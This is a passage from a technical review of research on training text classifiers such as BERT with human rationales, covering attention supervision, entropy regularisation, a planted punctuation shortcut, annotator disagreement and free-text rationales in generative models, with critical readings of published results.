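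This supports the idea that the loss interferes with memorisation whichever words it targets. It doesn't prove that the same mechanism produced the gains on correctly labelled data. The supervised models may also have had different learning rates, because the team tuned the rate separately for each loss.

A random target has a predictable part as well as a noisy one. If aᵢ is the attention on word i, tᵢ its randomly drawn target and t̄ᵢ the average of that target over many draws, the expected squared error is

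Σ (aᵢ − t̄ᵢ)² + Σ variance(tᵢ)

Only the first term depends on the model. It is lowest when attention equals the average target, which is spread almost evenly over the words. Random supervision therefore encourages diffuse attention on average, while also pushing attention in each text toward randomly chosen words that no general rule can predict.

Diffuse attention might be useful by itself. Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, trained BERT to spread its attention without any rationales or word lists. For each token i, they computed the entropy of its attention weights:

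Hᵢ = −Σⱼ aᵢⱼ ln aᵢⱼ

Entropy is highest when a token attends equally to every position. They averaged it over the tokens in each layer, added up the averages for the 12 layers, and subtracted a multiple of the total from the classification loss. They hoped that a token such as "girl" would then take in more of its context and be less able to trigger a hate prediction by itself.

They tested for bias with template sentences, using AUC to measure how well a classifier separated hateful from harmless sentences that mention the same identity term. On an English misogyny dataset, the entropy loss raised this AUC from 71.0 to 80.1, compared with 78.1 for the word-list penalty of Kennedy and colleagues. Without "woman" and "women" on the list, the penalty's AUC fell to 68.6. F1 for misogynous posts in the real test set was 70.8 with the entropy loss, 70.2 with ordinary training and 60.5 with the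 word-list penalty.

Results were weaker on the other two datasets. On Italian templates, the AUC rose only from 47.3 to 48.6, still slightly worse than random guessing. On a collection of English tweets, F1 for hateful posts rose from 70.1 to 91.9, but 88% of those posts were hateful, so a classifier that labeled every post hateful would have scored about 94.

The English result shows that changing attention can reduce bias even when the training doesn't indicate which words matter. A fall in bias after rationale training is therefore weak evidence that the model learned from the rationales.

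Herrewijnen and colleagues also included an entropy baseline, which did no better than ordinary training with BERT. It isn't a close replication, because it covered only the CLS token's attention in the last layer. Its sign may also be wrong. The team scaled each explanation loss to start equal to the classification loss, which is positive, and minimizing a positive term proportional to entropy makes attention more concentrated. Taken literally, the published formulas therefore reward concentrated attention, the opposite of what Attanasio and colleagues wanted, though the code may handle this differently.

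### Planting a shortcut in the punctuation

Because nobody knows exactly which cues a model uses in ordinary film reviews, Herrewijnen and colleagues planted a known cue in 25%, 50% or 75% of 500 training reviews. They changed every full stop and question mark to an exclamation mark in the altered positive reviews, and every full stop and exclamation mark to a question mark in the altered negative ones.

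They tested each model on reviews with the planted cue, reviews with the cue flipped so that positive reviews had question marks, and unmodified reviews. These test sets distinguish three kinds of model. Let p be 1 if all the punctuation is exclamation marks, −1 if all of it is question marks, and about 0 in an unmodified review. Let w be 1 if the opinion words are positive and −1 if negative. Each model predicts positive when its score is above zero.

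| Score | Planted cue | Flipped cue | Unmodified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10p | right | wrong | guess |
| 10p + 2w | right | wrong | right |
| 2w | right | right | right |

The model in the second row has learned to use the opinion words, but the punctuation still overrides them whenever the two disagree.

The next table gives BERT's macro F1. In cells with two figures, the first is for human rationales and the second is for random words. On reviews with the planted cue, every model scored at least 0.99.

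| Loss | 25% altered: flipped | 25%: unmodified | 75% altered: flipped | 75%: unmodified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| Entropy | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.57 |
| Attention mass | 0.23 / 0.11 | 0.88 / 0.91 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.64 / 0.59 |
| KL divergence | 0.11 / 0.08 | 0.91 / 0.89 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.82 / 0.62 |
| Absolute error | 0.10 / 0.08 | 0.90 / 0.90 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.78 / 0.43 |
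| Squared error | 0.27 / 0.09 | 0.90 / 0.86 | 0.01 / 0.00 | 0.83 / 0.57 |
| Order loss | 0.07 / 0.07 | 0.87 / 0.84 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.76 / 0.77 |

With squared error and 25% of the reviews altered, human rationales raised F1 on the flipped reviews from 0.07 to 0.27, while random words raised it to 0.09. Even 0.27 is well below what guessing would give, so BERT still followed the punctuation in most flipped reviews.

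When 75% of the reviews were altered, ordinary BERT did little better than guessing on unmodified reviews. Training with human rationales and squared error raised its F1 there from 0.55 to 0.83, while random words raised it only to 0.57. But flipped F1 stayed near zero. As in the second row of the toy table, BERT learned to use the opinion words but still relied on the shortcut. A developer who tested only on unmodified text would probably conclude that BERT no longer relied on it.

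The random targets excluded exclamation and question marks, so they too drew some attention away from the shortcut. This rarely helped BERT, so human rationales probably helped by showing the model which words to attend to, as well as which to ignore. With the order loss, however, random words did as well as human ones on unmodified reviews after training with 75% of reviews altered.

In a separate test with 50% altered, raising λ, the strength of supervision, improved flipped F1 when the targets were human rationales but not when they were random words. This is good evidence that the content of the rationales matters. It also suggests that a λ chosen for classification accuracy may be too low to counter a shortcut, as Ross and colleagues had warned about their gradient penalty.

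DeBERTa depended less on the shortcut from the start. These are its flipped F1 scores with mean absolute error.

| Reviews altered | Ordinary | Human rationales | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| 50% | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 75% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.20 |

Human rationales had the highest score each time, and F1 on unmodified reviews stayed between 0.88 and 0.95. But with only three runs, the individual differences are uncertain. At 25%, the 0.21 gap between human rationales and random words has a standard error of about 0.24. Random words may also have helped at 75%.

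Apparent errors in the published tables make the uncertainty hard to measure. For models trained on human rationales, the standard deviations are the same at all three shares of altered reviews, which is very unlikely with separate runs. DeBERTa's results for ordinary training and the entropy baseline are identical throughout, and its average scores with squared error are the same for human and random words in every column, so those rows can't support a comparison.

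### Why SHAP missed the change

Herrewijnen and colleagues also inspected their models with SHAP, which scores a word by how much adding it changes the output, averaged over many combinations of the other words. They calculated these scores for 100 test texts per dataset (21 for stance) and measured how well they matched the words people had marked. They report that the SHAP scores didn't follow the changes in attention.

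The clearest results are on SST, where human rationales, with the full training set and KL divergence, raised the plausibility of BERT's attention from an AUC of 0.49 to 0.83. SHAP's AUC fell from 0.64 to 0.61, the same as with random words. This agrees with what Ferreira and colleagues found with other non-guided methods.

The film reviews are a weaker test because supervision often changed attention very little on them. With the full training set, attention's AUC was 0.64 for ordinary BERT and between 0.63 and 0.70 with human rationales. Across all the human-rationale runs on film reviews, attention and SHAP scores had a rank correlation of 0.7, probably because both rose with the amount of training data.

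In the punctuation experiment, the model's behaviour changed but SHAP's AUC barely did. With squared error and 75% of the reviews altered, training on human rationales raised F1 on unmodified reviews by 28 points, while SHAP's AUC was 0.55, compared with 0.54 for ordinary BERT. The AUC may be a poor way to detect this change. Suppose a review has 25 punctuation marks among its 456 unmarked tokens. Even if all 25 fell from the top of SHAP's ranking to the bottom, the AUC would rise by at most 25/456, or 0.055. The total SHAP score of the punctuation marks would be much more sensitive, but the team doesn't report it.

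The flipped test set measures reliance on punctuation more directly because, like the fixed-word deletion test, it changes the same kind of token for every model. With squared error and 25% altered, BERT's F1 fell by 0.93 between the planted and flipped sets after ordinary training, by 0.91 after training with random words and by 0.73 after training with human rationales. So human rationales reduced BERT's reliance on punctuation, but most of it remained.

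## How good are human rationales as a training target?

A classifier that matched its annotators' marks perfectly might still be no more accurate. Annotators leave out evidence and disagree about which words matter, and the words that convince a person may not be enough for a model. A weak result from rationale training could therefore be due to flaws in the marks rather than in the training method.

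### What annotators leave out

Carton and colleagues studied human marks in six datasets: the film reviews, SST, e-SNLI, WikiAttack (Wikipedia comments, some containing personal attacks), FEVER (checking a claim against a Wikipedia passage) and MultiRC (reading comprehension). They expected complete marks in all but the film reviews and FEVER, where the marks cover a single unbroken passage.

One FEVER text says that the album *No Way Out* came out in July 1997, and the claim to check gives the same year. The human rationale left out the album's title. When the model saw only the rationale, the probability of its original label fell by 0.995. In a WikiAttack comment with two insults, the annotator marked only one, although the instructions were to mark every attack. Deleting the marked insult lowered the probability of the original label by 0.001, because the other insult remained.

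Marks can also be correct but useless to a particular model. In an e-SNLI pair, a man "sits" on a couch in one sentence and is "laying" on it in the other. The annotator sensibly marked those two words, but the probability fell by 0.998 when the model saw only them. Carton and colleagues attribute this to the model not having learned the rule that makes the two words decisive.

### Are the marked words enough for a model?

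Carton and colleagues computed the sufficiency and comprehensiveness of human rationales across whole datasets, using four types of model. RoBERTa, an encoder similar to BERT, was the most accurate of the four, but on five of the six datasets the rationales were less sufficient for it than for logistic regression or a random forest.

They also found that the raw scores need a baseline, because a model may favour one label even when it sees no text. They rescaled each score by how far the probability falls when the text is empty:

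normalised sufficiency = 1 − (fall with only the marked words) / (fall with an empty text)

normalised comprehensiveness = (fall without the marked words) / (fall with an empty text)

Both scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Suppose a model gives "negative" a probability of 0.95 for a full review and 0.80 for its marked words alone, a fall of 0.15. If an empty text gets 0.50, a fall of 0.45, normalised sufficiency is 1 − 0.15/0.45, or 0.67. If an empty text already gets 0.80, the score is 0, because the marked words add nothing to the model's existing bias towards "negative".

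Normalisation made a large difference on WikiAttack, where harmless comments have few or no marked words. RoBERTa predicts "no attack" for an empty text, so before normalisation an empty rationale looked almost perfectly sufficient. Even normalised scores can be unstable. On FEVER, sufficiency kept changing during training after accuracy had settled.

Accuracy is easier to interpret. Carton and colleagues tested RoBERTa on the marked words alone, after training it either on full texts or on only the marked words. In four of the six datasets, at least one of these models was more accurate than a model trained and tested on full texts. Carton and colleagues judge the marks strong on this measure for FEVER, MultiRC and the film reviews, mixed for e-SNLI, and poor for SST and WikiAttack. Much of the evidence on unfamiliar data and non-guided attributions comes from models trained on SST, so better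 marks might have produced larger gains in those tests.

They also deleted random fractions of the marks. In the film reviews, SST and WikiAttack, the remaining marks were often still sufficient, which suggests that many marked words repeat the same evidence. A uniform attention target trains the model to weight all of them equally, even if two or three would be enough to determine the label. In MultiRC and e-SNLI, the marked words depended more on one another, so deleting a few marks reduced sufficiency more.

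### Missing words cost more than extra ones

In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton, Kanoria and Tan studied which word-selection errors hurt a classifier. An ordinary BERT model got 68% of MultiRC questions right from the full text and 74% from only the words people had marked. When the researchers deleted marked words at random, this advantage lasted until about 40% were gone. Adding as many irrelevant words as there were marked ones did much less harm. On FEVER and e-SNLI, a selection needed more than 90% of the marked words to be useful.

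The marks didn't help on every text. BERT got 26% of the MultiRC questions wrong when given only the marked words, and it had answered 27% of those correctly from the full text. Hiding the unmarked words therefore changed about 7% of all answers from right to wrong and about 13% from wrong to right, for a net gain of 6 points. Any large edit to the input would change some answers, so this doesn't prove that the marks were bad for the 7% that became wrong.

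They used these findings to change the training of a model made of two BERT networks, one that selects words and one that classifies the text from the selection. The usual explanation loss for this design treats an error on any word as equally serious. They tried four changes:

- Count errors on marked words up to five times as heavily as errors on unmarked ones.
- Select whole sentences instead of single words.
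- Tag the selected words instead of hiding the rest, so the second network still sees the full text.
- Apply the explanation loss only to texts that the second network classifies correctly from the marked words alone.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last column gives the percentage of marked words that the selector found.

| Dataset | Ordinary BERT | Usual explanation loss | Best variant | Marked words found: usual → best |
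|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 68.1 | 67.0 | 71.2 | 52.9 → 78.4 |
| FEVER | 90.2 | 90.7 | 91.5 | 76.7 → 79.1 |
| e-SNLI | 89.7 | 87.8 | 90.1 | 76.0 → 86.2 |

The best variant's gain over ordinary BERT was statistically significant on MultiRC and FEVER but not on e-SNLI. Ordinary BERT's accuracy on the marked words alone would have predicted this order. Compared with its accuracy on the full text, it was 6 points higher on MultiRC, 1 point lower on FEVER and 16 points lower on e-SNLI. Comparing these accuracies is a useful check before training, although three datasets are too few to establish a rule. The check can mislead if the model is trained on the marked words. BERT trained on them reached nearly 100% accuracy on e-SNLI, probably because the highlighting rules differ by label, so the marks reveal the label.

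Each best variant was chosen from 72 configurations, or 36 for e-SNLI, so the gains may be somewhat inflated. In a regression over all the configurations, which is less prone to this problem, extra weight on marked words had the largest positive coefficient on every dataset, though it wasn't significant on e-SNLI. Restricting the explanation loss to useful rationales had no significant effect on MultiRC and lowered accuracy on the other two datasets, possibly because the selector then had less to learn from.

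The three best variants all mark the selected words and leave the rest of the text visible. The classifying network could still use any unmarked word, so its higher accuracy doesn't show that it relied on the marked ones.

### Do sufficient rationales help more?

Kamp and colleagues tested more widely whether sufficiency predicts gains. They trained BERT, ModernBERT and two small left-to-right language models, Pythia and GPT-Neo, three times on each of 14 tasks from six datasets. Three of the datasets were SST, HateXplain and e-SNLI. In the fourth, AURC-8, the model decides whether a sentence contains an argument on a given topic, and the marks cover the argument. In the last two, CoNLL-chunk and CoNLL-NER, the model decides whether a sentence contains a certain type of phrase or name, and the marks cover that phrase or name.

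They compute sufficiency for the correct label and call it contextual impact, because it is the difference that the unmarked words make to that label's probability. At zero, the context makes no difference. A positive value means that it helps, and a negative value means that it gets in the way. Kamp and colleagues expected marks with a low contextual impact to be the most informative, and therefore easier for a model to identify and more helpful in training. They measured these two outcomes with ratios:

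TC = token F1 of a model trained to find the marked words / token F1 of giving every token the commoner label

AR = F1 with attention supervision / F1 with ordinary training

AR was above 1 in 27 of the 56 combinations of model and task. Its 95% interval was entirely above 1 for five of BERT's six improvements, three of Pythia's seven, two of ModernBERT's eight and none of GPT-Neo's six. These intervals are rough because each is based on only three runs.

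The largest gain for BERT was on AURC-8 when the test topics differed from the training topics. The table gives AR with its interval.

| Model | Same topics | New topics |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.01 (1.00–1.01) | 1.14 (1.10–1.18) |
| Pythia | 0.93 (0.85–0.99) | 0.93 (0.83–1.05) |
| ModernBERT | 1.01 (0.99–1.02) | 0.97 (0.93–1.02) |
| GPT-Neo | 0.99 (0.97–1.01) | 0.97 (0.91–1.01) |

BERT's F1 on new topics rose from 0.69 to about 0.79, close to its 0.82 on familiar ones. None of the other three models improved on new topics. Ordinary BERT had more to gain because it had done unusually badly there, scoring slightly below Pythia and ModernBERT despite being far ahead of the other models on familiar topics. Kamp and colleagues had no random-word control, so the gain may not depend on which words the annotators marked.

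Contextual impact did not predict either ratio. For BERT, its rank correlation with AR across the six datasets was −0.49, which was in the expected direction but not significant (p = 0.33). It did not correlate with TC. With six datasets, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. TC also has little room to vary on some tasks. Only about 1% of the words in CoNLL-chunk are marked, so labelling every token as unmarked gives an F1 of at least 0.97. Kamp and colleagues rescaled both ratios to allow for this before correlating them.

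Next they looked at individual texts, where the relationship was often reversed. On AURC-8 with new topics, the supervised BERT was right 62 percentage points more often on the tenth of texts with the highest contextual impact than on the tenth with the lowest. They conclude that contextual impact describes how the marks and their context interact, not how informative the marks are.

At least part of this pattern follows from the definition of contextual impact. In a task with two labels, contextual impact can exceed 0.5 only if the model gives the correct label a probability above 0.5 on the full text, and so predicts correctly, and it can fall below −0.5 only if the model predicts wrongly. Kamp and colleagues report these thresholds on AURC-8. They computed contextual impact from the ordinary model, but a supervised model trained on the same texts will share many of its errors, so the result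 is weak evidence about the rationales.

They also tested the ordinary and supervised versions of BERT and Pythia with the unmarked words deleted, which is half of the fixed-word test described earlier. If supervision had taught the models to rely on the marked words, contextual impact should have moved closer to zero. It didn't, and in some cases it moved further away or varied more. Models can behave oddly on fragments of text, but this result agrees with the evidence that attention supervision often changes reliance little.

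### When annotators disagree

A single target for each text also hides disagreement between annotators. Muscato and colleagues report Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha for rationales is 0.49 on HateXplain and 0.62 on HateBRXplain, a set of 7,000 Portuguese Instagram comments that two experts annotated. *Learning to Explain* (2026) reports 0.46 for HateXplain and 0.84 for a version of SST. But for SST, two people checked rationales that a language model had written, and it is easier to agree on a suggested answer than to choose the same words independently.

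People also disagree when they judge a model's explanations. Muscato's team had five people rate the words that a supervised model highlighted in 40 HateXplain posts. For one sexist post, plausibility ratings ranged from 1 to 4 out of 5.

Suppose one annotator marks "dull", another marks "lifeless" and a third marks "dull and lifeless". A majority target contains "dull" and "lifeless". A union target also contains "and", while an intersection target is empty. A graded target assigns 0.67 each to "dull" and "lifeless" and 0.33 to "and".

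Kamp and colleagues compared the union of annotators' rationales with their intersection on HateXplain. They recommend the union, partly because it mostly gave a higher AR, the ratio of F1 after training on rationales to F1 after ordinary training. But this advantage comes from weaker baseline runs. Ordinary training doesn't use rationales, so the baseline F1 should be the same in both comparisons, apart from variation between runs. For ModernBERT, it was 0.499 in the union comparison and 0.547 in the intersection comparison. Multiplying these by the ARs of 1.22 and 1.14 gives an F1 of about 0.61 with the union and 0.62 with the intersection. BERT and GPT-Neo also come out almost level, and Pythia does slightly better with the intersection.

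Muscato and colleagues trained Supervised Rational Attention with several targets. The graded version also uses graded labels and a different loss, so it changes more than the rationale. They also define a target that covers every word, but don't include it in their main results.

| Target | HateXplain: macro F1 | HateXplain: IoU F1 | HateBRXplain: macro F1 | HateBRXplain: IoU F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
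| Majority | 0.682 | 0.539 | 0.906 | 0.716 |
| Union | 0.662 | 0.484 | 0.897 | 0.321 |
| Random | 0.659 | 0.557 | 0.904 | 0.373 |
| Graded (KL divergence) | 0.673 | 0.530 | 0.909 | 0.429 |

The random target's IoU F1 on HateXplain, 0.557, is the highest in that column, but it can't serve as a random-word control or as more evidence that human choices don't matter. The paper says only that the tokens are "randomly sampled", without saying whether they come from the whole text or from the words that annotators marked. In an average post, 5.5 words drawn from the whole text would share only about 1.3 with the human marks, for an IoU of 0.13, and a model trained on such targets would have little chance of scoring 0.557. If the tokens come from the annotators' marks, the target is a smaller human rationale and the score is unsurprising. Sampling from the marks fits the numbers better, and Muscato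 and colleagues introduce the target as a way to capture variation between annotators, but that isn't enough to settle which method they used.

Muscato and colleagues conclude that softer targets, such as the graded and union versions, generally do better. But they used a single random seed, so small differences between the rows could be noise. The majority row for HateXplain matches the averages published in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* to three decimals, which suggests that Muscato and colleagues copied those figures instead of retraining the model.

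The gap between the majority and union targets on HateBRXplain is too large to dismiss as noise, but it is hard to explain. The original method keeps a word if at least one of the two annotators marked it, so the majority and union targets would be identical. Either Muscato and colleagues used a stricter rule for this dataset, or something other than the target lowered IoU F1 from 0.716 to 0.321.

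## Should explanations be targets, inputs or priors?

*When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (Hase and Bansal, 2022) distinguishes three roles for explanations. A model can learn to predict annotators' marks (targets), read them alongside the text (inputs), or train under a constraint based on them (priors). Only one common design limits what the classifier can rely on. In that design, a separate network selects some words and deletes the rest before the classifier runs, though the deleted words can still affect which words the network selects.

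### Three places for an explanation

Training can be described as a search for the parameters θ that are most probable given the texts X and their labels Y:

p(θ | X, Y) ∝ p(Y | X, θ) × p(θ)

An explanation can be added to Y as a target or to X as an input. It can also shape the prior, p(θ), which favours some models over others before the labels are taken into account.

Attention supervision and attribution penalties belong with the priors. Maximising the product above is the same as minimising

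−ln p(Y | X, θ) − ln p(θ)

Maximum a posteriori training minimises −log p(data | θ) − log p(θ). The first term is the classification loss. If p(θ) is proportional to exp(−λ × explanation loss), the second term is λ times the explanation loss plus a constant. The sum is then the usual objective for explanation regularisation. This prior depends only on the explanation, not on which words the model relies on.

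The roles can overlap. Hase and Bansal classify Zaidan and colleagues' method as a prior because it constrains the classifier's weights. But the method's constraint for the word "dull" is equivalent to adding to the training set a negative review that contains only that word, which is an ordinary input with a target.

### A task that needs explanations

Hase and Bansal built an artificial task to find out when explanations help. Each text is a sequence of 20 integers, and the label depends on whether one particular integer appears more often than another. The first integer, the index, identifies two candidate pairs, and the second determines which pair to compare. For example, the explanation for index 962 lists 80, 40, 17 and 27. The model should compare the number of 80s with the number of 40s if the second integer is 1, and the number of 17s with the number of 27s if it is 2.

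The training set had 5,000 sequences and 500 different explanations. Without explanations, RoBERTa classified 62.2% of test sequences correctly, and 87.1% when trained on ten times as much data. With the original 5,000 sequences, accuracy rose above 98% when a second network retrieved explanations from the training set for RoBERTa to read. No one had to write explanations for the test sequences, because each shared its index with some training sequences.

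Hase and Bansal (2021), a longer report with the same title, also tested whether explanations can steer a model away from a spurious correlation. The irrelevant pair of integers always gave the same answer as the relevant one in training, but only half the time at test. Even with the correct explanation for every sequence, RoBERTa's accuracy was about 75%, the score expected from a model that can't tell which pair matters. Listing only the relevant pair didn't help, even when the irrelevant pair was uninformative in training. So a model can receive a correct explanation and still not use it as a person would.

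### When explanations help

Hase and Bansal draw six conditions from these experiments. The most general is that the explanation must help the model work out something that is harder to infer from the text alone. When the training set contained only two different explanations, RoBERTa did as well without them as with them. The other conditions are specific to retrieval:

- **A link:** some easily computed feature must connect a text to its explanation. Without the index, accuracy fell from 98.6% to 54.7%.
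- **Relevance:** explanations must be useful for other texts. When every test index was new, retrieval added 7.6 points if similar indices had similar explanations and 4.3 points if they didn't.
- **Interpretation:** the classifier must be able to learn what the explanations mean.
- **A competent classifier:** training both networks together from the start failed.
- **A competent retriever:** an ordinary pretrained RoBERTa did about as badly at retrieval as one with random parameters.

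Retrieval gave no significant gain on real data. The table shows percentage accuracy with the full training sets. The task in SemEval and TACRED is to identify the relation between two entities in a sentence.

| Dataset | Training texts | Explanations | RoBERTa alone | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 549,367 | 549,367 | 91.06 | 91.41 |
| SemEval | 7,016 | 203 | 76.94 | 76.91 |
| TACRED | 68,124 | 169 | 88.29 | 88.59 |

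Across nine combinations of dataset and training size, the differences ranged from −0.35 to +0.63 points. For comparison, increasing the TACRED training set from 5,000 to 10,000 texts raised the accuracy of RoBERTa trained without explanations by 1.28 points. Hase and Bansal suggest that at least one condition was not met on each dataset, but they can't say which.

These results don't show that inputs work worse than priors. On the full e-SNLI data, the gain from retrieval was 0.35 points with a margin of error of 0.79. Stacey and colleagues got a significant gain of about the same size from attention supervision on the same task, but they averaged many more runs.

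Hase and Bansal still consider inputs the most promising role for free-text explanations. They cite several studies in which predicting them as targets didn't improve accuracy. For language tasks, they knew of only one successful use of them as priors, by Stacey and colleagues, who reduced each explanation to a set of words. Some of the evidence for inputs comes from *Can language models learn from explanations in context?* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022), which found that explanations in a prompt can help, but only with large models.

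### Marks as targets

The simplest way to use the marks as targets is to add a second output, or head, that labels each token as marked or unmarked. Both heads share an encoder, so the encoder's vectors must contain enough information to identify the marked words. But the head that classifies the review doesn't have to use that information. The model could correctly label "dull" and "lifeless" as marked and still base its prediction on "plot".

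Kim, Lee and Sohn (2022), in *Why Is It Hate Speech?*, train BERT in two stages. In the first, called masked rationale prediction, the model receives the full text with some of the annotator's marks and predicts the rest. For example, given that "dull" is marked, it predicts whether "lifeless" is too. In the second stage, they replace the output head and train the model to detect hate speech without any marks. The method therefore uses marks as both inputs and targets. The second stage also starts from the parameters learned in the first, which act as a kind of prior.

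One argument for training on token labels is that it avoids a problem with attention supervision. If annotators mark nearly every word of a hateful post, the attention target is almost uniform, much like the target for a normal post. Token labels still distinguish the two, because the hateful post is labeled with nearly all ones and the normal post with all zeros.

The table gives results on HateXplain, multiplied by 100. The bias score measures how well a model separates harmless posts about a targeted group from hateful or offensive posts about other groups. The last column shows how well LIME's scores match the human marks. The first two rows come from Mathew and colleagues.

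| Training | Macro F1 | Bias score | AUPRC with LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 67.4 | 70.9 | 74.7 |
| Attention supervision | 68.7 | 74.5 | 72.2 |
| Predicting hidden words first | 67.5 | 67.7 | 76.5 |
| Predicting all the marks first | 69.3 | 74.6 | 77.7 |
| Predicting half the marks first | 69.9 | 74.8 | 79.2 |

LIME wasn't part of the training, so the rise in its plausibility is better evidence than a rise in a score that the training guided directly. But predicting hidden words, which uses no human marks, produced 1.8 of the 4.5 points. The published scores have no error estimates. Kim and colleagues used test scores to compare different shares of hidden marks, so the best result may be slightly overstated. They didn't delete the same words for every model, so the experiment doesn't establish a change in reliance on the marked words.

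### Marks as inputs

A developer could give the classifier only the words a person marked, such as "dull" and "lifeless", but then someone would have to mark every new text. The marks can also reveal the label, as they do in e-SNLI.

In a select-then-predict model, which uses hard attention, an extractor selects words and the classifier reads only those. Kim and colleagues cite a 2016 sentiment model of this kind by Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola. Human marks can serve as training targets for the extractor, but the model doesn't need them at test time.

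The classifier can't use a deleted word directly, provided that the extractor passes on the selected words themselves and not their contextualised representations.

As in the earlier example with "!", the extractor's selection can still carry information about the words it deletes. Training the extractor to match human marks discourages this but doesn't rule it out. To measure how much deleted words matter, a developer could change a deleted word such as "plot" and rerun the extractor. Any change in the prediction would have to come through the selection.

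The loss in accuracy varies. *What to Learn, and How* is the source of the figures for this design in the table below. Its best variants left the unselected words visible, so they lacked the guarantee.

### Marks as priors

Attention supervision and attribution penalties need no marks at test time and leave the whole text available to the model. Neither guarantees a limit on reliance, although some attribution penalties have reduced it in practice. The table includes two of Ferreira and colleagues' constrained designs, and only the rollout version seemed to change reliance.

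| Use of the marks | Guaranteed limit on reliance | Human marks at test time | Effect on classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target: masked rationale prediction | None | No | +2.5 macro F1 on HateXplain |
| Input: human-marked words only | Classifier can't use deleted words | Yes | Varies, and marks may reveal the label |
| Input: words chosen by an extractor | Classifier can't use deleted words directly, but the extractor can | No | −1.9 to +0.5 points with the usual loss |
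| Prior: top-layer attention, constrained | None | No | Almost none on SST |
| Prior: attention rollout, constrained | None | No | −3.3 points of F1 on SST |

The results come from different models and datasets, so the last column isn't a ranking. If a developer needs to rule out direct use of certain words, deleting them from the classifier's input is safer than training the model to ignore them. A developer who already knows which words to exclude can delete them with a fixed rule, which also keeps the extractor's choices from leaking information about them.

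### Free-text rationales in generative models

Generative language models usually learn from rationales written in sentences, such as "The reviewer describes the plot as dull and lifeless, so the review is negative." The rationale is only a target if the model writes the label first, but when the model writes the rationale first, it also becomes an input for predicting the label. But the review is still part of the input, so the model can ignore the rationale and use any word in the review.

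*Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared training on answers alone with training on rationales followed by answers. The team used LLaMA-2-7B and 18 datasets, with 20,000 training examples each. GPT-3.5 wrote the rationales, and the team kept only those that led to the correct answer. At test time, each model answered each question ten times, and the team used the most common answer.

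Rationales raised accuracy by more than 40 points on all four maths datasets and also helped on two sets of science questions. But accuracy fell on 11 of the other 12 datasets, which included sentiment analysis, paraphrase detection and natural language inference. These tasks are much closer to the ones used in rationale training. Repeating part of the study with other models and stronger rationale writers gave the same mixed pattern.

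Gains were larger on tasks where the answer-only model did badly. Zhu and colleagues fit a line to this relationship, but the published formula appears to have the wrong sign, since it predicts a gain of at least 67 points on every task. With the sign reversed, it predicts a gain only when answer-only accuracy is below about 84%, which many ordinary classifiers already exceed.

On 12 of the 18 datasets, models trained on rationales were also better calibrated than models trained only on answers, meaning their confidence was closer to their accuracy. Calibration doesn't show whether the stated rationale determined the answer.

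Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, looked for a better way to combine labels and rationales. They assembled 34 Chinese datasets, had a commercial language model write 252,507 rationales, usually showing it the correct label first, and trained Qwen1.5 models of different sizes. The table gives average scores on five tasks over three runs. The model trained to write the rationale before the label also did so at test time, while the others gave the label directly.

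| Training | 0.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 73.39 | 88.51 | 91.38 |
| Rationale, then label | 61.25 | 80.02 | 87.03 |
| Label, then rationale | 68.09 | 84.42 | 89.88 |
| Separate examples, shared loss | 70.47 | 86.98 | 90.99 |
| Separate examples, separate losses | 77.03 | 88.81 | 91.78 |

Only separate losses for the label and the rationale consistently beat training on labels alone. A shared loss averages over all the tokens, so a long rationale can outweigh a short label. If the label is one token, the rationale is 99, and every token is equally hard to predict, the label contributes about 1% of the loss. Averaging the label and rationale losses separately gives each half the weight. Explanation regularisation already separates the two terms, so λ can control the balance between them.

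The gain was 3.6 points for the smallest model but less than half a point for the two larger ones in the table. It was sometimes bigger on tasks left out of training. On stance detection, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 87.0 when trained only on labels from the other tasks and 89.4 when trained on their rationales as well, though this experiment was run only once.

Writing a rationale before the label still hurt the models trained with separate losses, lowering the score at 7 billion parameters from 88.81 to 81.81. Shi and colleagues examined cases where only the direct answer was right and found that most errors came from misunderstanding part of the text, not from faulty logic. To classify "the plot is dull and lifeless", a model answering directly may need only the word "dull", while a full analysis creates more chances for error.

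Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*, trained T5-Large and OLMo-7B to produce a label and then an explanation, using either human explanations from e-SNLI or machine-written ones from a fact-checking dataset. They tested the models on 19 unfamiliar datasets covering inference, fact-checking and errors in machine-written summaries. With 128 training examples per label, selected the same way from each dataset, OLMo's average F1 was 63.2 after training on fact-checking and 55.7 after training on e-SNLI.

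Yang and colleagues didn't compare their models with one trained on labels alone, so their study can't show whether explanations improved accuracy on unfamiliar data. They also report that models that predicted labels more accurately tended to produce better explanations. Part of this link comes from the measure, which judges every explanation against the correct label, so a model that predicts the wrong label and explains it coherently will usually get a low score. The human ratings cover only correct predictions, but they measure plausibility (whether the explanation justifies the label) rather than faithfulness.

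All three studies used models released in 2024 or earlier, and none supervised attention with human highlights. Kamp and colleagues did this in 2025 with Pythia and GPT-Neo, but these were small models trained as classifiers, and few tasks showed a clear gain. Larger generative models also mix information between positions, so the same loophole would remain.
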